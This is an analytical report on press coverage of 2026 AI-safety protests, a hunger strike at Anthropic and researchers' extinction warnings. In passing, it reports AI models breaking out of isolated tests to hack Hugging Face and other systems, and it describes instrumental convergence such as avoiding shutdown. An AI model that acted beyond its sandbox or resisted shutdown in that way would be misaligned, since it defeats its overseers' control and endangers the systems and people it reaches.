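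| San Francisco, March 2026 | Dozens; organizer expected about 140 | March | None obvious | Campbell's report | The demand for a pause |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Hundreds | March | None obvious | Mission Local | Turnout |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, October 2026 | About two dozen | Rally | Walkout in 50 cities and campuses | KQED | The demand for a freeze |
| Anthropic, San Francisco, November 19, 2026 | Over 100 | Rally and blocked doors | First day of trading | KQED, Mission Local, KTVU | Arrests (KQED, Mission Local); the stock market debut (KTVU) |
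| Anthropic, San Francisco, from November 23, 2026 | One, joined at times by others | Hunger strike | Recent stock listing | Tom's Hardware, TechSpot, Gizmodo | The hunger strike |

The table includes these eight protests because journalists covered them, so any feature they share may also be common among protests that nobody reported. For example, if most unreported protests also took place outside famous companies, choosing a famous company would not explain the coverage.

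### Why reporters came

Many newsrooms have reporters who cover AI companies full time. When protesters gather at OpenAI, these reporters already know the company and have editors who want stories about it. A protest about an obscure chemical plant might have no obvious reporter to cover it. The table fits this explanation reasonably well, since every outlet, with the possible exception of Campbell's, either specializes in business or technology or is local to the protest.

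The companies' fame probably matters too. Seven of the eight protests took place at AI companies' offices, and all nine headlines about the 2026 San Francisco protests name at least one AI company. Gizmodo illustrated its article on Callender's hunger strike with an agency photograph of Amodei. The British finding about industry targets is consistent with this. But WIRED covered the smallest rally, which took place outside a government building, so a protest can get coverage without being at a company's office.

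Small protests at AI companies may get press coverage because the companies are famous or because newsrooms have reporters assigned to them. These explanations are hard to separate, since newsrooms assign reporters to famous companies. If AI reporters also covered small protests at little-known AI companies, their assignment would be the better explanation.

The two largest San Francisco protests offer some evidence that a news peg helps a protest get coverage. In July, when nothing in particular was happening at the companies, hundreds of people marched, and Mission Local published captioned photographs with a short introduction. In November, a smaller crowd came to Anthropic on the day of the largest stock offering on record. KQED, Mission Local and the television station KTVU all reported on it that day. Katsuyama's headline put the stock market debut first and the protest second, making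 the protest part of a business story. The stock listing probably explains much of the difference in coverage, but the arrests must also have helped, and other outlets may have covered the July march.

Protesters can also create their own news peg by coordinating rallies across cities. About two dozen people outside one San Francisco office would normally be a very minor story, but in October they were part of a walkout in 50 cities and campuses, two weeks before the midterm elections. KQED reported their rally as part of a national event.

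Hunger strikes depend less on being timed to an event. The strikes of 2025 had only a few participants and no obvious event to tie them to, yet national business and technology publications covered them. This is surely in part because the story of one person risking their health is easier to tell than the story of 300 people with different concerns walking past Google. A hunger strike also lasts longer than an afternoon march, so a reporter who misses the first day can still cover it on the eighth, and editors can put a new day count in the headline.

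Callender understood the value of publicity. Ferreira quoted him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go 40 days or more. On Thanksgiving, he and several supporters sat around a table with empty plates. Davis's article included Callender's post about it and mentioned the "non-meal" below the headline. Other groups have also used theater, such as PauseAI, which held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025.

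A striking image or personal story can also draw attention to one person in a crowd. At the November protest, KQED singled out Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Pho's report for Mission Local opened with a photograph of three police officers arresting Reichstadter.

### One story, several articles

Technology sites often rewrite one another's stories, so a protest can get more articles than the number of reporters who went to see it. A mistake about the date in coverage of Callender's hunger strike shows how this works. Callender started posting daily updates on November 23 and called November 26 day four, so day three was November 25. 88Z AI published an article about day three on November 26. On November 27, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both still reported that he was on day three, and TechSpot linked to the 88Z article. Davis credited Tom's Hardware with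 spotting the story but also linked to Callender's own posts, and correctly reported that he was on day five.

The Ukrainian site InternetUA then repeated the mistake. Its article *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) appeared on November 28, crediting 88Z AI and another Ukrainian site. It still said Callender was on day three, although he was on day six by then. It also reversed his remark about bad press. Callender had threatened Anthropic with bad publicity if it made him continue for 40 days, but InternetUA reported that he didn't want to protest for that long because it might give the company bad publicity.

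Rewriting helps small protests get coverage because once one site has published the basic facts, an editor elsewhere can run the story without sending anyone to San Francisco. As a result, article counts exaggerate how many journalists independently judged a protest newsworthy. Anyone studying the coverage should first group the articles that rely on the same original report. Repeated errors, such as the wrong day, can help identify them.

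### Protests that may have gone unreported

One way to find protests that the press ignored is to check the organizers' own records. An early list by PauseAI has fifteen entries between May 2023 and February 2024, including two that PauseAI says were not officially its own. Only four entries give a company as the location: two at OpenAI and one each at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. That is about a quarter of the list, compared with seven of the eight protests in the table.

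This difference is consistent with protests at companies being more likely to make the news, but the comparison is rough. Several entries give only a city, so some of those protests may have taken place outside a company too. The list also covers an earlier period than the table, and activists may since have shifted their focus to companies.

The protests most likely to have gone without coverage are those with no obvious link to a news event and no famous target. PauseAI lists one in Melbourne in June 2023, three in London between June 29 and July 18, and one in the Netherlands in August. A researcher could search news archives for each of these dates and compare the protests that were reported with those that were not, much as McCarthy and colleagues did using police records. The researcher would also need turnout figures, which PauseAI's list does not give.

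The search would have to include local newspapers, because a search of only national ones could easily miss articles like Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. The article covered PauseAI's mock trial for the Islington Tribune, which serves part of north London. It quoted a protester who had flown in from Philadelphia and warned that AI would "kill you and your kids".

Organizers' lists also have gaps. PauseAI has little reason to list blockades by Stop AI, and a group may forget a protest that only four people attended. Some activism isn't meant for reporters. For example, *One year of PauseAI UK* records that in October 2025 the group screened Trazzi's documentary about a proposed California AI law at Parliament to inform legislators.

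### What the articles told readers

News coverage of a protest may not tell readers what the protest is about. *Reporting demonstrations* (Wouters, 2015) describes the protest paradigm as a routine among journalists. To measure how often reports on the Washington protests fit this paradigm, Smith and colleagues had coders classify 635 reports as mostly about the protest as an event, mostly about the underlying issue, or a mixture.

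| Main focus of the report | Share of 635 reports |
|---|---|
| The protest as an event | 34% |
| A mixture | 41% |
| The underlying issue | 24% |

About two-thirds of the reports gave the protesters' issue at least some attention. Reports of protests with arrests, violence or counterdemonstrators gave it less, and were more likely to favor the authorities. But coders saw a slant in only 27 percent of the stories, and most of those favored the demonstrators. The study can't show that arrests caused reporters to neglect the issues, because protests with arrests may differ in other ways. For example, many of the arrests and much of the violence in the sample came from demonstrations involving the Ku Klux Klan.

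KQED's report on the November protest at Anthropic covered the protesters' concerns, which ranged from a financial bubble to companies using models they can't control, and their call to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. For Anthropic's position, the article used a statement from the company's website rather than a spokesperson's reply to the protesters. According to the statement, such technology is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." A reader could reasonably conclude that the company and the protesters agreed about part of the danger.

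Pho was more critical of Anthropic. The opening paragraph described protesters reminding the public that the company had invoked the end of the world on its way to a lucrative stock listing, and the line under the headline made a similar point. In Entman's terms, this is a moral judgment of the company. The police appear in the second paragraph. An article can therefore have a headline and photograph that fit the protest paradigm while its text largely accepts the protesters' view of the company.

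The reports also labeled the protesters differently. KQED called the demonstrations "anti-AI protests" in the line below its headline, while KTVU's summary described "AI researchers and community members." KQED's label could suggest that everyone there rejected AI altogether. KTVU's description doesn't mention that some of the crowd belonged to Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban.

Callender's demands were harder to report because they were complicated. TechSpot reported that he would stop if any one of eight conditions was met. Anthropic could meet one by adding a warning titled "AI might kill everyone" to all its products, and another by ending its AI development and spending at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He would also stop if a treaty halting AI development were ratified, if California or the federal government halted recursive self-improvement,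 or if his health fell below limits he had set. The remaining conditions were a collapse of civil infrastructure, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, and a better use for his time.

Davis covered many of the same points but listed the warning, the halt and the lobbying money together as "other demands", without making clear that the warning alone would be enough, which makes Callender sound less flexible than he was. Davis also described instrumental convergence, which Callender wanted the warning to explain, as the idea that AI can achieve its goals in unanticipated ways. The term actually means that the same steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, may be useful for AI systems with very different goals. TechSpot explained this correctly, although it also joked that two of Callender's other conditions sounded "pretty sensible."

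Both articles gave far more space to the demands than the protest paradigm would predict, perhaps because the demands were unusual enough to be entertaining. But Davis's error is significant, because someone who read only the Gizmodo article could remember exactly what Callender wanted Anthropic to publish and still misunderstand why he thought AI was dangerous.

Companies rarely answered the protesters directly. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis, and OpenAI declined to comment on the London march, according to Intelligibberish. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that no dialogue from Anthropic was reported during the 30-day hunger strike in 2025, despite the media coverage. Silence can help a company, since it gives reporters less of a dispute to write about, but it also leaves the protesters' account unanswered. In Callender's case, TechSpot pointed out that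 Anthropic's own prospectus had warned investors of much the same danger.

Some of the reports also contain factual errors or contradictions. Fortune gave Reichstadter's age as 45, while Decrypt, a site that covers cryptocurrency and technology, gave it as 56. KQED put OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco's Bayview district, and Hunter put it in Mission Bay. These details hardly affect what readers think about AI, but they are a reason to check how a news report describes a protest's size or demands before relying on it.

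### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

The 20-year-old suspect in the attempted firebombing of Altman's home on April 10, 2026, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. In one message, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's online forum. Stop AI said he asked there whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped using the forum after a moderator told him yes.

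Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman that when she landed, reporters were asking her about the attacker. Elmore had to explain who had used a chat server not run by her American organization, how PauseAI vetted its volunteers and whether it opposed violence. She said the group was being "smeared" by the association. The headline of Goldman's article described PauseAI and Stop AI as "anti-AI groups facing questions". The article included responses from both groups, but most of it covered violence and the groups' histories, and little of it covered what a pause would involve.

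Reporters had reason to ask these questions. The suspect had used both groups' forums, and five months earlier OpenAI had told employees to shelter in place after callers warned police that Stop AI's other co-founder, Sam Kirchner, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Readers needed to know about these connections. But even a peaceful group that answers such questions well can lose the chance to talk about its demands.

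Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of "AI panic", told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalize young and anxious people in search of a purpose, even if nobody openly calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urged activists to take seriously how soon humanity might go extinct. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocated violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom." She also blamed prominent writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing that when they keep insisting extinction is imminent, no one should be surprised if a follower takes extreme action.

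Elmore replied that PauseAI explicitly prohibits violence and tightly controls its messages to avoid association with extreme views. She expected the public to learn to tell peaceful activists from isolated attackers as the subject became more familiar. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack increased the importance of nonviolent organizing, which gives people "something other than violence to do."

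Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought that ignoring people's concerns could cause resentment and, at the margins, extreme behavior. His example was the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections. He also said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

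Weiss-Blatt's explanation is plausible, but the two cases can't establish it. Someone who is already frightened or inclined to violence may seek out groups that talk about extinction, in which case the group's language didn't cause either. Sizemore's and Lubrano's explanations have the same weakness, because nobody knows how many people might have become violent without a peaceful group to join. Researchers could get better evidence by following people over time, including those who heard the same warnings and never joined a group.

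The disagreement also depends on whether the warnings are true. Telling anxious people that extinction is imminent does harm for little benefit if the danger is remote, but if the danger is real, staying quiet could lead to far more deaths than the rhetoric might. Campaigners could choose their words more carefully, but they would still have to say that many people might die.

Coverage of the protests eventually moved on from the attack. Hunter's headline in July was about turnout, KQED's in October about the demand for a freeze, and the November headlines about arrests and a stock listing. In December, Pho (2026) raised almost the opposite question from Weiss-Blatt's in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, asking whether the AI safety movement was ready for "drastic measures". The article's summary described a gap between how urgent the movement's members think the danger is and how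 willing they are to take such measures.

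## How researchers' warnings became news, from 2023 to September 2026

In September 2026, a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic led to about two weeks of heavy coverage, during which human extinction became the top story on American network newscasts. AI researchers had been giving similar warnings for more than three years. Journalists had reported those warnings too, but mostly as stories about the famous or well-placed people who gave them.

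### Earlier warnings

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The New York Times began its headline with the name of Elon Musk, who had signed the letter along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that the letter closely resembles the warnings of 2026, including in its complaint about an "out-of-control" corporate race.

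On May 1, 2023, the Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Its headline called him "the Godfather of A.I." Some of the dangers he described were much nearer than extinction, such as fake images and text that people can't tell from real ones. Campaign Strategy's essay *AIs War On Truth* (2025) cites the article for its warning about fakes. Later that month, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement that the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) notes that the heads of the top American laboratories were among them. Headlines led with the word "extinction" and the fact that industry leaders had used it.

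In the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. The Times led with insiders' fears of a "reckless" race rather than the request for whistleblower protections. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI that spring and told the paper he saw a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

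In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Hinton, Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and many headlines began with the royal couple.

### September 2026, day by day

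In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models, during what should have been an isolated test. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models about a week later, and Meta also acknowledged one. That month, more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter urging the US government to prepare measures to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site SFist.

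On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

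Coxon's argument was narrower than those lines suggest. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the dangers but kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

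Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, working on how to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. Hubinger said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

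By Thursday, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected statements from nine current and former AI company staff, including Coxon and Hubinger. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that there was still no viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious, declining to give a probability of literal extinction, but he called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

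News organizations began covering the story on Wednesday, September 9, when CBS News and the BBC reported Hubinger's estimate. That evening, Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper, and Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Coxon also got a Wikipedia article that Wednesday.

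Published figures for the size of Coxon's audience vary because they count different things. The Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Forlini (2026), Fortune's senior AI reporter, gave more than 150 million views by the afternoon of September 10. Zeteo showed 24.1 million views for the thread's post about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, and 40.2 million for Hubinger's reply to it. View counts can exceed the number of people who read a post, because someone who scrolls past it several times may count more than once, and many of those who scroll past never read it.

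By Friday, September 11, the story was competing with political news. Fox's *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) describes an episode of a Fox News media podcast that covered Coxon, Vice President JD Vance's part in the Republican midterm convention, and President Trump's proposal to send $5,000 checks to American adults. But according to the episode's title, politicians and pundits had begun to repeat the warnings.

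The story then grew because the companies' leaders joined in. On Monday, September 14, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's "Today" with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) reported that AI was the top story on all three networks' evening newscasts that week. Bonilla thought ABC and NBC echoed "hysterical fears" while CBS let viewers make up their own minds.

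On September 15, David Muir began ABC's "World News Tonight" with President Trump's response. Trump had called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a high-IQ president. Muir contrasted this with the position of three of the top AI companies, which now agreed it was time to slow down. The story had become a dispute between a president and some of the country's most valuable companies, and television can keep covering a dispute like that more easily than a resignation.

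The next day, Yaktu's *Les géants de l’IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on a joint body to assess the risks of advanced models, inspired by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The researcher Bilal Chughtai had also quit Google DeepMind, warning that AI could kill everyone. Charles's *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (2026) covered his departure for BroBible, a men's site better known for sports, so coverage had spread well beyond the technology press.

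After that, journalists increasingly reported on the coverage itself. The public radio program On the Media covered what it called a feverish debate in its September 19 episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). The Irish Times ran a media column on September 22 about whom readers should believe. By September 24, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode described the news cycle in the past tense and placed Coxon's recent Fox News interview at its "tail end".

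Television coverage revived briefly when a scheduled event, Trump's September 29 meeting with AI executives at the White House, gave it a news peg. The next day, Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, accused ABC and CBS of a "melt down" over the meeting's failure to produce regulations.

The heaviest coverage seems to have lasted about two weeks, an estimate based on when commentators began to look back on it. The available counts are too narrow to check this. Yaktu drew on 150 articles from 66 outlets for its story about the joint oversight body, which gives some idea of how widely one episode spread. Decoding Fox News (2026), in *Fox News*, summarized 20 hours of a single network for the week ending September 20. To measure the whole wave of coverage, a researcher would have to run the same search terms on the same outlets for every day from July to October.

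### What happened to "more than 10 percent"

Hubinger, who was still in charge of alignment science at Anthropic, was giving his personal view. His figure was a minimum and covered ten years. He also said he considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about later systems that could improve themselves.

Some outlets reported nearly all of this. The Chinese technology site TMTPost included the number, the period, the speaker's job and the caveat about existing models in a two-paragraph report, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. Tom's Hardware fit most of it into a headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Other outlets left some of it out. The table compares the original with headlines, summaries and one broadcast, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*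 (2026), the ABC broadcast as quoted in Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), and Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026).

| Version | Who holds the view | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Anthropic's alignment science lead | More than 10% | Next decade |
| CBS News, headline and summary | A top Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | None given |
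| Tom's Hardware, headline | An Anthropic safety researcher | More than 10% | Next 10 years |
| Maxwell, headline | An Anthropic researcher | 10% | Within 10 years |
| Open Magazine, summary | "Some experts", privately | Double-digit | Within a decade |
| ABC, September 15 | A "former AI researcher" | Greater than 10% | In a decade |
| Brown, summary | People in the AI industry | None given | "Within the decade" |

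ABC probably combined two people when it attributed the 10 percent estimate to a "former" researcher. Coxon had left Anthropic, but Hubinger had made the estimate. The difference matters for how viewers judge the claim, because a former employee may have a grievance or be out of date. Viewers who heard ABC's version would not have known that Hubinger was describing the state of his own team's work while his employer prepared to sell shares to the public.

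Open Magazine seems to have made a similar mistake. Coxon had written that senior people expressed fear in private, and Hubinger had given his estimate publicly under his own name. The magazine's summary merged the two into several experts giving an estimate in private, which makes the estimate sound more widely shared and more secret than it was.

Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is a lower limit, so someone who believes it might think the chance is 12 percent or 50 percent. Maxwell's headline dropped "more than", which turned the limit into an estimate, although the article quoted Hubinger's post in full. Maxwell's opening sentence also made the danger conditional on a lack of proper safeguards, a condition that doesn't appear in the post. Stanciuc overstated the warning, writing that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, when Hubinger had said only that it was not clearly on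 track.

The deadline also became unclear. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, roughly 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Brown's phrase "within the decade" could mean either. A viewer who followed the story for a week could easily have concluded that Anthropic's experts saw a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030, which neither Coxon nor Hubinger had said.

Some critics thought the number should never have been published. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people without technical training, including journalists, hear "10%" from an alignment lead and assume it is an expert estimate. Gold points out that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Reporters therefore have good reason to call the figure a personal judgment, as Stanciuc did. The argument for leaving it out is weaker,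 because readers would learn even less about what Hubinger thinks from "could kill all humans", which is compatible with a chance of one in a million.

### Why this warning spread further

Two days after Coxon resigned, Lichtenberg (2026) asked *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noting that people had been saying much the same thing for years. The table lists the September warnings alongside the earlier ones.

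| Warning | From inside AI companies | Resignation | Probability given | Recent break-ins by AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Mostly not | No | No | No |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | In part | No | No | No |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | Yes | Some signatories | 70%, in one signatory's interview | No |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Mostly not | No | No | No |
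| Coxon and Hubinger, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | More than 10% | Yes |

The security incidents stand out in the last row. Being an insider can't be the whole explanation, since Hinton and the 2024 signatories were insiders too. Neither can a resignation or a frightening number, since Kokotajlo had both in 2024 and his number was much higher than Hubinger's. Before July 2026, a reporter who wanted an example of AI escaping human control had to describe a laboratory test or a hypothetical. In September, reporters had real break-ins to cite. The Associated Press mentioned them near the top of its story on Coxon. When Guthrie asked Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic how worried people should be, he said "extremely worried" and brought up Hugging Face.

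The table leaves out other things that were new about the last warning. Current employees had seldom agreed publicly, in such numbers, with a colleague who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, so business reporters were already watching them. The table compares only six warnings, all famous enough to be remembered, so almost any difference between the last one and the rest could look like the cause. Chance could also have played a large part.

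Researchers could fairly easily test how including a probability affects whether a warning spreads. They could show editors or ordinary X users otherwise identical warnings, with and without a probability, and ask which they would publish or share. The same experiment could vary whether the speaker still works at the company and whether he has resigned in protest. The view counts on X are suggestive but can't replace such an experiment. Hubinger's reply had about 80 times as many views as Wolfe's, which gave no probability, and 20 times as many as Wang's. But Hubinger was more senior and answered sooner, and either could have brought him a larger audience.

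Because security incidents can't be assigned at random, the best available test is to compare similar resignations before and after July, and there are few of them. Chughtai's is useful because, like Coxon, he resigned from a leading laboratory after the break-ins and used similar language. If journalists wrote much less about him than about Coxon, the incidents alone cannot explain Coxon's coverage, though some editors may have passed over Chughtai because they had just run a similar story.

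The role of social media depends on whether the audience came before or after the news coverage. Stanciuc's article appeared about seven and a half hours after Coxon's thread. Fortune mentioned the 100 million people in the line below its headline, so by Thursday the size of the audience was part of the news. But articles also send readers to posts, so some of that audience may have come from the coverage. Hour-by-hour view counts from X would show how large the audience was before the first big outlets reported the story, and whether it jumped when they did.

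On present evidence, the most likely reasons Coxon's warning spread further than Kokotajlo's are the break-ins and the fact that current employees publicly agreed with it. These reasons explain the first week of coverage better than the second, when Guthrie led with company leaders asking for a slowdown and Muir led with Trump's reply. Either story might have reached the top of a newscast without Coxon.

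### Was it marketing?

Many people suspected that AI companies benefit when their employees call AI deadly. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes the case without accusing anyone of lying. OpenAI and Anthropic were planning stock listings worth around a trillion dollars. To justify such prices, their technology has to be among the most powerful in history. A machine that could wipe out civilization sounds that powerful and, Serazio writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." AI is also extremely expensive to build, and the investment will pay off only if people adopt it throughout their lives. Even a sincere and correct warning can therefore work as advertising.

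Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers expressed the same fear in private but toned down their language for the press. If he is right, that counts against the view that the companies are deliberately promoting fear, since they would then have good reason to repeat in public what they say in private. But this rests on Coxon's word, and it concerns motives, while Serazio's claim is about effects, which even honest people may not intend.

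A better reply comes from Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI, which found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In these commercials, AI helps people run a book club or write a fan letter. So when companies pay for publicity, they seem to prefer to present their product as helpful rather than terrifying. Serazio could answer that commercials are for customers and that different things impress investors. Researchers could test this by showing investors a description of an AI company with or without an extinction warning and asking what they think the company is worth.

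The speakers had mixed incentives. Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry. According to Gizmodo, he told Axios that he would not profit from a rise in Anthropic's value because he had left before his shares vested. But Bode says that Coxon had already made "a small fortune". Both could be true, since Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and his statement to Axios covered only Anthropic. He also gained public attention, going from obscurity to national television in a day.

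Employees who stayed had more at stake financially. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would destroy his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still do so once the stock listing made them rich. Hubinger's position is harder to see as salesmanship, because he told prospective investors that the company had no plan for its central safety problem. Yet Anthropic has always presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, and speaking openly about danger fits that reputation.

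Company leaders had a clear commercial interest in a slowdown that applied to everyone, because it would keep the leading companies ahead. A slowdown that applied only to the three leading companies would let others catch up. Reporters could have asked each company leader which kind they wanted.

### Was it bad journalism?

Bode complains that reporters repeated the industry's story without checking it. He argues that doomsday talk helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, prepares the way for laws that protect them from competitors, separates executives from the consequences of their decisions, and distracts people from less fantastical harms. He thinks it also suits news organizations, which can chase clicks without challenging anyone rich or powerful. He says the press based the story on executives' unsupported comments and the "vibes" of a man who had been at Anthropic for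 four months, while the New York Times promoted Coxon's resignation as a rebellion that would change everything.

Some of this is fair. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed and what he feared, and neither is evidence that AI will kill anyone. The July break-ins were real, but a model getting into computer systems without permission is far less serious than human extinction. Fortune's headline also exaggerated Coxon's time at Anthropic, which matters for judging how much he could know about the company. It referred to three years "at the lab", although the Associated Press text beneath it made clear that the three years covered both companies.

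Bode misstates the warning, however, when he says Coxon believes that software has already become sentient and is thinking about killing everyone. Coxon told Anderson Cooper that he was scared of AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not of what current models can do. He did invite some of the confusion by saying in an interview with CBS News, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), that AI development "doesn't look that different" from "Terminator".

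Bode also holds Coxon's politics against him. On Fox News, Coxon said Trump could make a good deal with China and agreed with him that global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed. People might reasonably wonder how Coxon judges AI researchers' forecasts if he dismisses those of climate experts. But that has little bearing on whether he accurately described what AI researchers say to each other, and several of them confirmed his description.

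Critics outside the United States made similar complaints. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, Prévost (2026) called the coverage a failure of journalism and a media panic that delighted the industry. Bonilla, who shares few of Bode's political views, also suspected the networks of helping AI companies, and accused the media of campaigning for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

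A Fox News column made a different objection, that the networks were frightening people with "forecasts, not facts". It mocked Guthrie for sounding the alarm in the first seconds of her program and compared Muir's introduction to a disaster movie. The tone of both broadcasts is hard to defend. The phrase "Doomsday warning!" encourages alarm before viewers learn who is warning them or why. An anchor could have reported the same call for a slowdown calmly, as Bonilla thought CBS had.

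But forecasts can be news. Broadcasters report hurricane warnings before the storm arrives, and they had good reason to tell viewers that the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow down. AI warnings have less evidence behind them than hurricane forecasts, which draw on thousands of tracked storms, so anchors have reason to explain the uncertainty. Fox was also not a neutral judge of its rivals. Decoding Fox News, a newsletter critical of the network, says that Fox spent the week ending September 20 defending the AI industry, and calls this odd when polls showed that most Americans were worried about AI.

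Another objection, from Forlini, was that the warnings leave people anxious and unsure what to do. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, likewise found the coverage uncomfortably short on answers. Yet the 1,300 AI workers had asked for government measures to slow development, and in the days after Coxon's thread Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause it. Maxwell's article, under a headline about the death of all humans, did not mention the workers' letter until about three-quarters of the way down.

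## Experiments on what AI risk stories do to readers

Critics of the September coverage disagreed about its effect on the audience. The Fox News column said the networks were frightening people, while Bode said doomsday talk distracted them from less fantastical harms. Researchers have tested versions of both claims by giving people texts about AI risk and recording their answers to questions.

The best of these studies are survey experiments, which assign the texts at random so that the groups start out about equally worried. Suppose a computer picks 500 of 1,000 people to read a story about AI wiping out humanity, while the other 500 read nothing. Everyone then rates their worry about AI from 1 to 10. The treatment effect is the difference between the two averages, for example:

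6.4 − 6.0 = 0.4 points

Two random groups will differ a little even if the story has no effect. If each group has 500 readers and the standard deviation of individual answers is 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.16. A measured difference of 0.4 points would then have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers could be fairly sure that the story raised worry, but not whether it did so by a little or by most of a point. The average also wouldn't show whether every reader moved slightly or one reader in ten moved by four points.

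### The distraction argument

The experiments bear most directly on the distraction argument. In its strongest form, the argument is that voters, reporters and legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time, and they take cues from each other about which ones. Extinction is the most dramatic thing anyone can say about AI, and famous scientists and company leaders are saying it. On this view, their warnings draw attention away from biased software, fraud and job losses, which already have victims and which governments could regulate now. AI companies benefit, because a debate about hypothetical future systems delays rules for the products they sell today.

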